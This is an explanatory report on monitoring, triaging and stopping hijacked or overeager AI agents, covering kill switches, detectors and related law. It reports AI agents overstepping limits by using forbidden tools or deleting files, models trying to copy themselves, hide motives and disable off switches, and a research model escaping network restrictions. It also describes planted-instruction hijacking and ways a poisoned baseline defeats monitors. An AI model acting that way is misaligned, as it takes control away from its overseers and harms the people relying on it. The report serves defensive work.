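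Software and on-call staff can act quickly only if somebody has already authorized them to. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA is urging tighter access controls and advance authorization. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) similarly recommends a policy that assigns responses to defined scenarios, software to enforce it and a severity scale. The document is voluntary and mainly concerns highly capable agents in training and evaluation. It also classes actions caused by a planted instruction or a backdoor as "instructed", so a hijacked agent falls outside its definition of a control incident, although its methods would still suit such a case.

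Operators should take as much care in lifting a restriction as in imposing it. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want operators to confirm before a restart that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work. The operator of an invoice agent should also remove the cause of the compromise, such as a false note in memory, or the attack will resume using the agent's access.

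### Two filters in a row

A second automated check can remove most false alerts before they reach a person. Suppose the fleet of 10,000 sessions, 10 of them compromised, passes through two detectors, each with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The first flags 9 compromised sessions and about 500 healthy ones. The second examines only those flagged sessions. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, it passes on about 8 real alerts and 25 false ones.

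| Filter | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| Two stages with independent errors | 8 | 25 | 24% |
| Two stages, second passes 30% of false alarms | 8 | 150 | 5% |

The last row is more realistic if both detectors use the same inputs. Suppose 6% of healthy sessions are hard negatives, for example because a supplier has changed banks. Each detector flags half of them and about 2% of other healthy sessions, so each has an overall false-positive rate of 5%. The first detector then flags about 300 hard negatives and 200 ordinary sessions. The second flags half of those 300 hard negatives, because it uses the same unfamiliar account number, but only about 4 of the 200 ordinary sessions. That leaves 154 false alerts, or 31% of the first detector's 500.

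Using a larger model for the second stage won't help much if it also receives only the account number. A supplier register would help, because it can show that the supplier did change banks. To measure the problem, the operator can calculate the share of the first stage's known false alarms that the second stage passes on. If that share is far above the second stage's usual false-positive rate, the two stages' errors are correlated.

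The second stage can't recover attacks that the first one missed, including any that a contaminated baseline has made look normal.

### What Google and Snowflake have built

Google offers a filter of this kind for agents on its cloud platform. Its *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. Statistical methods and small machine-learning models flag unusual sessions. A language model then examines those sessions and explains its verdict. A third layer can analyse individual tool calls and their arguments.

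Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of a user who asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time until the agent has retrieved the entire catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit rule, but the first layer detects the number of repeated calls. The second classifies the user's requests as systematic copying of the catalogue and reports a critical finding with a probability of 95%. It recommends measures such as limiting how often that user can call the tool.

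An employee taking stock could produce the same trace, so the operator should check whether findings with a stated probability of 95% are real about 95% of the time. The analysis runs after the calls to avoid slowing the agent down. An application can retrieve the findings and block later calls when a finding exceeds a chosen severity and probability, but the first harmful call will already have gone through.

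Snowflake, a data platform company, has built a two-stage engine for its own agents and plans to offer it to customers. The engine looks for agents that overstep their task and users who misuse them. A small model screens every trace, and a stronger reasoning model examines the suspicious ones along with the user's role and permissions.

Snowflake tested the engine for three weeks on about 6,000 sessions by security testers. The engine initially found risky activity by every tester, but raised no alerts once it took their authorised work into account. This adjustment avoids false alarms, but it could also hide a compromised agent belonging to a tester.

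In another trial, with about 12,000 traces from engineering staff, the engine flagged three people. In one case, an agent really had terminated a process for all users of a shared workspace. The other two were false alarms, caused by development work that resembled a network scan. The engine now processes about 18,000 traces a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36 a day.

These figures come from the company that built the product. They show that the number of alerts is manageable, but they don't measure how many attacks the engine misses. Google's overview reports no error rates. Independent tests can produce very different results, as Abbasi and colleagues' test of Meta's AlignmentCheck did.

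Academic designs face the same trade-off between cost and coverage. *ClawSentry* (2026) describes a multi-tier monitor that sent 12.2% to 15.5% of events to a more thorough review. Many operators could afford that if software did the reviewing, but not if people did.

### Saving the evidence before isolation

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* sets out an automatic sequence for alerts above a chosen severity. The software first saves a snapshot of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations. It then attaches a policy to the agent's account that denies every request, which revokes the agent's access but keeps the account for investigators. Finally, it notifies other workflows that depend on the agent so they switch to a fallback. For the invoice fleet, the fallback could be a queue that an employee works through.

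The snapshot comes first because quarantine can destroy evidence. An agent whose calls suddenly fail may end its session or overwrite its notes, erasing the malicious instruction that explains the attack. Without that instruction, the operator can't tell whether the alert was real or whether other agents have read the same text. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of Mitiga argues that stopping an agent is easier than identifying the right one in time and proving afterwards what it did. His company sells investigation tools, so he has an interest in this view, but the slow responses of 2026 support it.

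Taking the snapshot also gives the attacker more time. If it takes a minute, an agent as busy as those that attacked Hugging Face could carry out about five more actions. An operator could avoid this by first withdrawing permission for payments and deletions, then taking the snapshot, and then suspending everything else.

AWS warns against relying on staff to start the quarantine, because an agent could keep running for hours before they act. It also warns against stopping an agent's process without revoking its credentials, since anyone could then restart the agent with the same access. Staff can override the automatic sequence, but AWS recommends requiring more than one person to restore an agent.

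The guidance leaves the problem of contaminated baselines unsolved. AWS tells customers to establish baselines "during normal operation" and recommends software that keeps adapting them. As shown earlier, an adaptive baseline can come to count a slow attack as normal behaviour, so that the containment sequence never starts.

### Redirecting an agent

Some security companies prefer to correct an agent's course rather than shut it down. Check Point, for example, argues that a kill switch should be the last resort, according to the Finnish technology site ETN. In its view, hijacked agents are much rarer than agents that pursue their task too eagerly. When such an agent meets an obstacle, it may use a forbidden tool or delete files without any attacker involved. Stopping it also stops its useful work, such as a half-finished software migration. Check Point also expects users to look for ways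 around security software that interrupts them too often.

Its alternative is software that compares each planned action with the original task. The software allows safe actions, and when it blocks a dangerous one, it tries to offer the agent a safe way to continue. For example, if the invoice agent tries to pay an unknown account, the software could tell it to ask the purchasing department to confirm the account.

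Check Point found in a research experiment that offering a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as plain blocking, and that the agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did without any security. The experiment did not test a commercial product.

*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026), from Columbia University and the University at Buffalo, describes a system that tracks which data flows into each tool call and checks the flows against written policies. When a call violates a policy, the agent receives feedback specific to that policy and situation. On the AgentDyn benchmark, no attack succeeded, and agents completed more tasks than they did without a defence. This supports Check Point's claim, although these researchers also tested their own system.

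How well an agent recovers from a block depends on the guard. *TACT-Bench* (2026) compares several guards for agents that change records on a user's behalf. Agents still reached the safe outcome in 91.7% of the episodes in which one guard had blocked a call, but in only 64.6% of those in which a checklist-based guard had done so. The checklist guard also rejected a legitimate call in 101 harmless episodes, and 100 of these failed. Redirection therefore needs an accurate guard, because an agent can't complete its task if the guard wrongly blocks the only legitimate way to do it.

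Airlock Digital, another vendor, goes further and claims that blocking alone can make an agent behave more dangerously, because the agent then looks for another way to reach its goal. Help Net Security's *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint* (2026) describes the company's product, which tells the agent why it blocked an action and can suggest an alternative. The claim is plausible, but the announcement includes no test of it.

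The main objection to offering a safe alternative is that a hijacked agent may not take it. If an attacker has rewritten the agent's instructions, the attacker learns from each refusal what the guard checks for. An attacker with stolen credentials can ignore the advice. Check Point accepts this objection and says that hijacked agents must be stopped immediately and automatically, because people can't react fast enough.

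Some evidence suggests that a correction can work even after a planted instruction has misled an agent. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) examines 111 sessions in which an agent carried out such an instruction. The researchers went back to the moment before the harmful action and added a one-line reminder, which they found effective. In 32 harmless situations, the reminder never stopped the agent from calling a tool. But in one comparison it worked less often than the best direct change to the model's activations, which succeeded in 68% of cases, so the reminder failed in more than 32%.

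ClawSentry compared three responses to a suspicious software package: refusing it, giving the agent feedback while it worked, and adding a written warning. Attacks succeeded least often with refusal, and their success rate was 2 percentage points higher with feedback and 16 points higher with a warning. Agents also completed more tasks with refusal than with feedback, so redirecting them with feedback had no advantage here.

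An anomaly alert doesn't show whether the agent is overeager or hijacked. In the decision rule, redirection has a low C, so a weak alert can justify it. But for a hijacked agent L is low too, because the attacker can try again. A reasonable compromise is to redirect the agent once and suspend its credentials if it then seeks the same effect by another route. ClawSentry tracks denied actions for this purpose. Removing that feature raised the attack success rate by 6.6 points.

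This compromise is unsuitable when a single action can do all the damage, or when other evidence already points to an attacker. An agent that contacts an address known to belong to fraudsters should lose its credentials at the first attempt.

### Which alerts to check first

Analysts should prioritise alerts by expected loss, not by score alone. Suppose one alert has a 20% chance of being real and concerns an agent that could lose $1,000. Another has a 1% chance and concerns an agent that could lose $100,000. The expected losses are $200 and $1,000, so the second alert deserves more attention even though it is probably false.

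OpenAI's guidance recommends assessing agents by their reach and "blast radius", roughly the systems an agent can access and the damage it could do there. An operator can estimate both before any alert arrives. The time each check takes also matters. If the first alert takes five minutes to check and the second takes an hour, checking the first saves $40 per minute of work and checking the second saves about $17, so an analyst should begin with the first. The exception is when a loss is about to happen, such as a large payment due within minutes, and that alert should be checked first.

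Staff time limits how many alerts the team can check. With $100,000 at stake, the decision rule would justify a $10 inquiry even into sessions without an alert, since 2 in 9,892 (0.02%) are compromised, but the team doesn't have time for 10,000 inquiries a day. The operator can instead set a daily limit, say 60 alerts, and check those with the highest expected loss. The threshold then changes with the workload, so a month-end backlog doesn't create more checks than the team can handle.

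But a fixed budget fails in a large attack. On the day described earlier, when a poisoned package compromised 500 sessions, the detector raised 495 alerts. A budget of 60 would leave 435 of them unchecked. The operator should therefore treat an unusually high number of alerts as an incident in itself and look for a cause that the flagged agents share. An attacker could also use up the budget by sending dozens of harmless invoices that look suspicious enough to trigger alerts. Grouping alerts with the same sender or cause makes this harder.

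### Auditing sessions that raised no alert

Every step so far begins with an alert, but there may never be one if an attacker was active throughout the baseline window. Within this pipeline, only random audits of sessions without an alert can reveal that the baseline is contaminated.

The auditor needs information from outside the baseline, such as who owns an address and who approved the copies sent to it.

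How the operator draws the sample greatly affects how quickly audits find a compromised agent. If auditors pick 20 of the fleet's 9,892 unflagged sessions at random each day, and 2 of those sessions are compromised, they will find a compromised one about every 247 days. If they instead pick one random session from each agent in turn, they cover all 250 agents in 13 working days, and an agent that copies every invoice to an attacker would fail its first audit.

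An attacker who diverts only one invoice in ten is harder to find. As with test invoices, the operator needs 22 audits of the same agent for a 90% chance of catching a diversion, which would take more than a year at this pace. The operator should therefore audit the agents that could do the most damage more often, but choose the sessions at random so that an attacker can't predict them.

Software can extend the audit. In Snowflake's trial with engineering staff, three reasoning models independently reviewed every trace, including those the engine had judged harmless, and people examined the traces on which the models disagreed. This is a sensible way to look for missed attacks, but models that agree can all be wrong for the same reason, so a person should also check a few of the traces on which they agreed.

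Audits also require complete records. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a separate Google product that keeps no information if it finds no incident. An operator who uses it needs another log, because the sessions to audit are those in which the product found no incident.

### Measuring whether triage works

Operators should measure precision separately for each response. Suppose an operator suspended credentials 400 times in a year and only one of the suspended agents was compromised. Precision is then 0.25%, below the 0.5% needed to justify suspension even with $100,000 at stake, so the threshold for suspension is too low. If 40 of the 400 had been compromised, the operator should consider suspending agents at lower scores.

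Recall is harder to measure because undetected attacks go uncounted. Operators can estimate it by staging compromises, but only for the kinds of attack the testers thought of. Random audits of sessions without an alert can limit how common missed compromises of any kind could be. If 300 randomly chosen sessions without an alert contain no compromise, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such sessions are compromised. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean audits.

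Response time should be measured from the first harmful action. A team that contains every flagged agent within ten minutes of the alert may still have missed an attack for months. The TechRadar article says that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 went unnoticed for 72 days. It also says that OpenAI took 84 days after a breach to notify Australia. Measuring from the alert would leave out those 72 days.

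Drills can reveal problems in the response. AWS recommends testing isolation, fallbacks and evidence capture every quarter. In a drill for the invoice fleet, the operator could stage a compromise in one agent and record how many payments go out before its access ends, whether the snapshot contains the planted instruction, and how long two people take to restore the agent. Running the same drill on a healthy agent would let the operator replace the assumed $500 cost of a false alarm with a measured figure.

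## What should trigger a hard kill switch

Suspending an agent's credentials usually prevents most of the loss, so a full stop is worthwhile only if a compromise is very likely (about 80% in the earlier example). An anomaly score rarely gives that much certainty, so a hard kill switch needs triggers that do not depend on the agent's past behaviour. It also has to work even if the agent resists it.

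### What a hard stop has to do

After ending the invoice agent's program, the switch must also revoke its passwords, access tokens and open logins, because an attacker who has stolen them can carry on without the agent. It must cancel queued payments and emails, and stop any sub-agents that the invoice agent has started to do part of its work. It must also keep the scheduler from launching the agent again the next morning.

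In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a drill that tests most of this. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless changes, some of them queued, and withdraws its permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently, without accepting the agent's dashboard status as proof, whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid and the delegated tasks ended.

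Revocation has to work on every system at once, as the blog jcmunera says in a summary of guidance on AI agents from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other agencies. An operator who waits for the next routine password change leaves the attacker with access until then.

The switch also has to work even if the agent disobeys. Semafor reports that AI models have tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable an off switch. A hijacked invoice agent wouldn't need to be that sophisticated, since a planted instruction could tell it to ignore requests to stop.

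OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a switch for the company's research systems that avoids this problem by cutting off the model's output. Each research job has an ID, which the software running the model checks with Control Room whenever the job requests output. If someone has stopped the job, the software refuses the request. A stop takes effect within 35 seconds of the decision. On their busiest day, the agents that attacked Hugging Face took about three actions every 35 seconds.

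A switch that cuts off only the model may leave the job's other software running, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. A script that the model started earlier could therefore still finish, so such a switch needs a second mechanism that cuts off credentials and network access.

CrowdStrike, a security vendor, announced a broader switch in November 2026, meant to terminate an agent, keep it from relaunching and remove its access to the company network. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), the version available at launch blocks only the agent's access to its model, through a gateway. Controls for individual computers, cloud services and identities were still in development. An attacker who had stolen the invoice agent's credentials could keep using them without the model.

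A kill switch cannot recall an email, reverse a settled payment or delete data from an attacker's computer. It also leaves in place whatever the agent wrote elsewhere, such as a false note in another agent's memory. Stopping an agent mid-task can cause further damage. If the invoice agent has sent a payment but not yet entered it in the ledger, the employee who takes over may pay the supplier again. The switch should therefore save a list of unfinished steps outside the agent.

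### Wiring the switch to an anomaly score

If the company connected the switch directly to its session detector, the switch would stop about 100 healthy sessions and 8 compromised ones a day in the fleet of 250 agents. If each false stop costs $20,000 and each real one saves $100,000, as assumed earlier, the false stops would cost $2 million a day and the real ones would save $800,000.

False stops also add up, because a hard-stopped agent stays down until someone restarts it. If each alert triggered a hard stop, a 1% false-alert rate per session and 40 sessions a day would put 33% of healthy agents out of service after one day (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) and 87% after five if nobody restarted them. Staff would have to restart dozens of agents every day, and they would probably soon do so with little checking.

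A kill switch triggered by anomaly detection would fire only by chance on an agent whose compromise is part of its baseline. It might instead stop the agent after somebody removed the attacker, because healthy behaviour would then look abnormal.

An outsider could also use the switch to halt the service. Suppose the detector flags half of all invoices that announce a change of bank. Sending an agent five such invoices would have a 97% chance of stopping it, so 1,250 emails could stop nearly all 250 agents. The sender would not need to break into anything or persuade an agent to make a payment.

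Monitors that need no baseline can also miss attacks. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Anthropic's test of a system in which AI watches for sabotage by other AI. Of 40 simulated attacks, the system caught 8 in all ten monitoring trials, 12 in only some trials and 20 in none. A kill switch wired to it would have missed at least half the attacks in every trial.

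Built In's *Does Your AI Agent Need a Kill Switch?* rejects scores for another reason, arguing that a model's confidence measures only its certainty in its own prediction, so a confident mistake passes the filter. This is a good objection to letting an agent's confidence decide whether an action goes ahead, but it applies less to an anomaly score, which a separate program calculates from the agent's actions.

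### Triggers that need no baseline

The table lists five triggers for a hard stop that work however long an attacker has been active.

| Trigger | What it misses | How it can fire wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a decoy credential | An attacker who needs only the agent's own credentials | A security scan tries every stored password |
| Contact with a forbidden destination | An attacker who uses a new or permitted address | The list is out of date, or an invoice contains a link that the agent opens |
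| A breached spending or rate cap | Theft that stays below the cap | A month-end backlog, or a fault that repeats the same task |
| A failed integrity check | Planted instructions in ordinary mail, and parts that were already malicious when approved | Someone installs a legitimate update without recording it |
| An authorised person's order | Any attack that nobody has noticed | A mistake, a stolen staff account or the wrong agent's name |

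A decoy credential is a password or key that no task requires. The operator leaves it where someone searching the agent's files would find it, and any attempt to log in with it raises an alarm. Because it has no legitimate use, false alarms should be rare once security scans are set to skip it. If each agent has its own decoy, the alarm also shows which agent's files the attacker searched. The agents that read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI in July might have set off such an alarm, but only if they had tried to log in with a decoy.

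An attempt to contact a forbidden destination is less conclusive evidence of compromise. An outsider can put a link to a known criminal website in an invoice, and an agent that opens links automatically will try to contact the site. The software should always block the connection, but it could reserve the hard stop for an agent that tries to send supplier data or credentials there, because a healthy agent has no reason to do that.

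Spending caps should come from contracts and budgets. A cap set at three times last month's payments is contaminated if those payments included theft. The fleet also needs its own cap. With a daily limit of $50,000 per agent, a poisoned package on all 250 agents could move $12.5 million in a day without breaching any individual limit.

ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* documents an automatic stop of this kind. The feature counts how often the same record, such as an incident report, triggers the same agent in one day. In its strictest mode, it sends warnings first, then disables the trigger if the count is above the limit for a third consecutive day. It is meant to save customers money by preventing pointless repetition. Three days would be far too slow to stop a thief, but the delay gives staff time to correct a harmless fault.

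Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, tries out similar limits in code, including a step cap, a spending ceiling and a breaker for persistent loops, and combines them with a pause that requires human approval. The step cap catches a runaway agent but cannot distinguish a five-step invoice fraud from a healthy session.

An integrity check compares a fingerprint of each component with the fingerprint of the version the operator approved. For the invoice agent, the software could check the instructions, tool descriptions and packages before every session. It can't check the memory this way, because the memory is supposed to change. A company that rents its model through an online service can't fingerprint the weights either, so it has to rely on the provider for that check.

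An order from a person is the most flexible trigger, but it is unclear who may give it. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises this question for agents built into business software, where either the vendor or the customer's head of IT might have the authority. For the invoice fleet, any on-call analyst should be able to act alone to stop one agent, but stopping all 250 should require a more senior person who can judge the consequences of the interruption.

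An incident at OpenAI in September shows why the company should decide in advance what triggers a hard kill switch. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. The monitor detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. Staff were unsure whether it should have stopped and ended it by hand about two and a half hours later.

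### Separating the switch from the detector

An attacker who disables the detector should not be able to disable the switch with it. If the detector is a language model that reads the agent's emails, an instruction planted in an email could mislead both the agent and the detector, for example with a false claim that the security team has approved a payment. A spending cap enforced by the payment service would still work.

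A detector and a kill switch that share a component can fail together. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes a detector and a kill switch that run as separate policies but identify agents by the same field in their access tokens, so the switch blocks the identity that the detector flagged. But if an attacker uses a token stolen from another agent, the detector will flag the token's owner and staff may stop the wrong agent. The switch also protects only the model gateways on which the operator has installed it.

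Logs need the same separation. The jcmunera summary recommends placing agents where they cannot write to logs and quarantining requests to delete logs. The log should also record every stop order, who gave it and what each system did in response. If this record exists only inside the detector and the detector fails, investigators cannot tell whether the switch failed or nobody used it.

The operator must also decide what happens if the switch itself breaks. Control Room refuses all requests when it is down, so an attacker gains nothing by crashing it, but every outage also stops healthy work. A control service that is available 99.9% of the time would halt the invoice fleet for almost nine hours a year. That is probably acceptable for invoices but not for an agent that handles emergency calls, which would need a backup control service or staff ready to take over.

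Credentials that expire by themselves limit the damage if a stop order never arrives. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends them in the IT Brew article. If the invoice agent's access lasts 15 minutes and a separate service renews it, the operator can end it by refusing the next renewal. An agent as fast as those that attacked Hugging Face could still take about 80 actions in that time, so expiry is only a backup.

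### Who or what should decide

Most companies that sell kill switches leave the decision to a person. An authorised administrator operates CrowdStrike's switch. According to MuleSoft's documentation, its system quarantines nothing without human review. JetStream's switch stops a single agent by revoking its access rights (Help Net Security, *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*), and an administrator triggers it by clicking a button (JetStream Security, 2026).

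A few systems can stop an agent by themselves. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes a Trust3 AI switch that works manually or automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set threshold. The Chinese news report *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (凤凰网, 2026) says the models that monitor OpenAI's research jobs either raise an alert or pause the job directly, depending on the risk. OpenAI told Axios that it wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

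Check Point is right that people react too slowly to stop a hijacked agent. Even a 30-minute response would have given the Hugging Face attackers time for about 160 actions. But the automatic stop Check Point calls for works only if the software can identify hijacked agents, and more than nine in ten of the session detector's alerts are false.

Ariel Parnes of Mitiga accepts that a kill switch is a useful brake, but told Cybernews that operators still need a way to decide when to use it. The fleet figures support him, because even a perfect switch wouldn't reduce the number of false alerts. His point applies less to decoy credentials and integrity checks, which can identify the affected agent and give a reason to stop it at the same time. They detect only some attacks, so the operator still needs people to investigate the rest.

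Containment is the better response to most alerts in the invoice fleet, and Smith (2026), in *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, would rely on it instead of a kill switch. A hard stop is still necessary when containment fails, for example if an agent finds another set of credentials after the operator has suspended its own.

### When a score may stop an agent by itself

Stopping an agent automatically on the basis of an anomaly score can make sense if a false stop costs very little. Suppose the invoice agent keeps no memory between sessions, and software can restart a verified copy and return the unfinished invoice to the queue for $50. If the stop prevents a further loss of $5,000, it is worthwhile when the probability of a real compromise is above 50/5,050, or about 1%. The session detector's average alert has a 7.4% chance of being real, so it passes that threshold. But this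 is closer to an automatic reset than to a hard kill switch, because the agent restarts at once. The restart also won't end an attack caused by a poisoned package in the copy.

OpenAI's research jobs are another case where a false stop does fairly little harm. A paused training run delays the researchers but doesn't leave suppliers unpaid, so automatic pauses are easier to defend there than in a company's accounts department. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published how many false alerts have led to stops, so outsiders can't check how much disruption these pauses cause.

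An alert can also justify an automatic stop if the detector's threshold is very high. To raise the probability of a compromise from 0.1% to 80%, an alert must be about 4,000 times as likely in a compromised session as in a healthy one. If the detector catches 40% of compromised sessions at that threshold, it must flag no more than 0.01% of healthy ones, or about one a day in the fleet. To show with 95% confidence that the detector meets this limit, the operator would need about 30,000 healthy sessions without a false alert, or three days of the fleet's work.

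Contamination can make such a threshold impossible to reach. If the attacker produced more than one in 4,000 of the actions in the baseline window, no single action can have a ratio of 4,000.

A more practical trigger is to require an independent signal to agree with the detector. Suppose an integrity check fails in half of all compromised sessions and in 0.5% of healthy ones, for example because of unrecorded updates. If its errors are independent of the detector's, both will flag 4 of the fleet's 10 compromised sessions a day and one healthy session every two days. Precision is then about 89%, which is high enough to justify a full stop even if suspending credentials would already have prevented most of the loss. The other six compromised sessions need a milder response or another trigger.

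When harm would be fast and irreversible, a stop prevents a greater loss, so a lower probability of compromise is enough to justify it. If an agent controls a pump that could flood a building within a minute, there is no time to wait for an analyst. But the anomaly score may also arrive too late, as it would have at PocketOS, where a single call deleted the database. The operator should therefore first block the agent from taking the dangerous action without approval. An automatic stop is then useful against an agent that keeps trying.

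If none of these conditions holds, a falling score can reduce an agent's authority without ending its work. In a design on AWS's architecture blog, an agent with a score of 71 to 90 can carry out actions and make changes, while one with a score of 41 to 70 needs human approval for risky actions. Demotion is immediate, but to regain the higher level, the agent's score must stay at least five points above that level's minimum for a whole observation period. This prevents the agent from switching back and forth between levels.

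### What industrial safety trips can teach

Chemical plants have for decades used automatic safety trips, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank exceeds a limit. Engineers derive the limit from what the tank can withstand, so the trip still activates if the tank has run at a dangerous pressure for a month. An invoice agent's spending cap can work the same way if it is based on what the company can afford to lose.

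Engineers distinguish a trip that fails on demand, doing nothing in a real emergency, from a spurious trip, which stops a healthy plant. Under the international standard IEC 61511, a trip at the lowest safety level may fail in at most one in ten emergencies, and one at the third level in at most one in 1,000. These limits apply to the whole chain from the sensor to the valve. A kill switch that always works but depends on a detector with 80% recall would fail in one emergency in five, which is too often for even the lowest level.

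Plants often use several sensors to reduce both kinds of failure. The table assumes that each sensor misses 1% of real emergencies, gives a false signal in 1% of checks on a healthy plant, and errs independently of the others.

| Rule for stopping the plant | Missed emergencies | Spurious stops |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor signals danger | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors signals danger | 0.01% | 2% |
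| Both of two sensors signal danger | 2% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three sensors signal danger | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The operator of the invoice fleet could likewise require two of three signals before triggering the kill switch, such as an anomaly alert, a failed integrity check and a payment to an account missing from the supplier register. The gain disappears if the signals can fail for the same reason, such as a contaminated baseline. For a similar reason, industrial designers keep the safety trip separate from the equipment that normally controls the plant.

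The comparison has limits. Unlike pressure, an attacker who knows a cap can deliberately stay below it. Engineers can also estimate how often a valve sticks, but nobody has good figures for how often attackers compromise agents. Drills can at least measure how reliably the switch itself works. About 300 successful drills in a row would show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time. That would take 75 years at AWS's recommended pace of one drill a quarter, but a company with 250 agents could reach 300 by testing each agent once or twice.

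Investors can react to the prospect of a trading halt. US stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% they close for the day. The 7% pause occurred four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016, with limits of 5% and 7%, and suspended it after four trading days, two of which had ended early. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. An attacker who expects an agent to be stopped soon may likewise steal as much as possible at once, so the operator should not give a series of visible warnings before a hard stop.

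### What the law requires

US congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on 23 July. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the bill as in committee, so it is not law. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering AI systems to others, if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million. These companies would have to be able to stop a model's output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

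Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown, after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. These include interference with a lawful shutdown, concealment from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The bill doesn't specify an anomaly score or any other technical trigger. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Ignoring the order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

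Covered incidents also include any loss of control, which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The definition sets no minimum level of damage. Read literally, it could cover an invoice agent that runs on a large company's model and follows a planted instruction to pay a fraudster. The model's developer would then have to report the incident within 15 days of learning of it. The Secretary's response would still have to be proportionate, so an order to shut down the whole model over one invoice is unlikely.

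The announcement by Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents a graduated response as part of the act, but the act's text only tells the Secretary to consider requiring one, with measures such as slowing a system down or switching to an earlier version. A related Senate bill followed in September. IT Brew reports that the Senate bill proposes an "emergency button" but mentions no condition for pressing it.

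Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. This duty does not apply yet, although the Help Net Security article on JetStream quotes a claim that the Act "now requires" it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

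An ordinary invoice agent probably does not count as high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants does. Article 14 requires that a person can stop a high-risk system, but leaves the provider and the operator to decide which events should lead to a stop.
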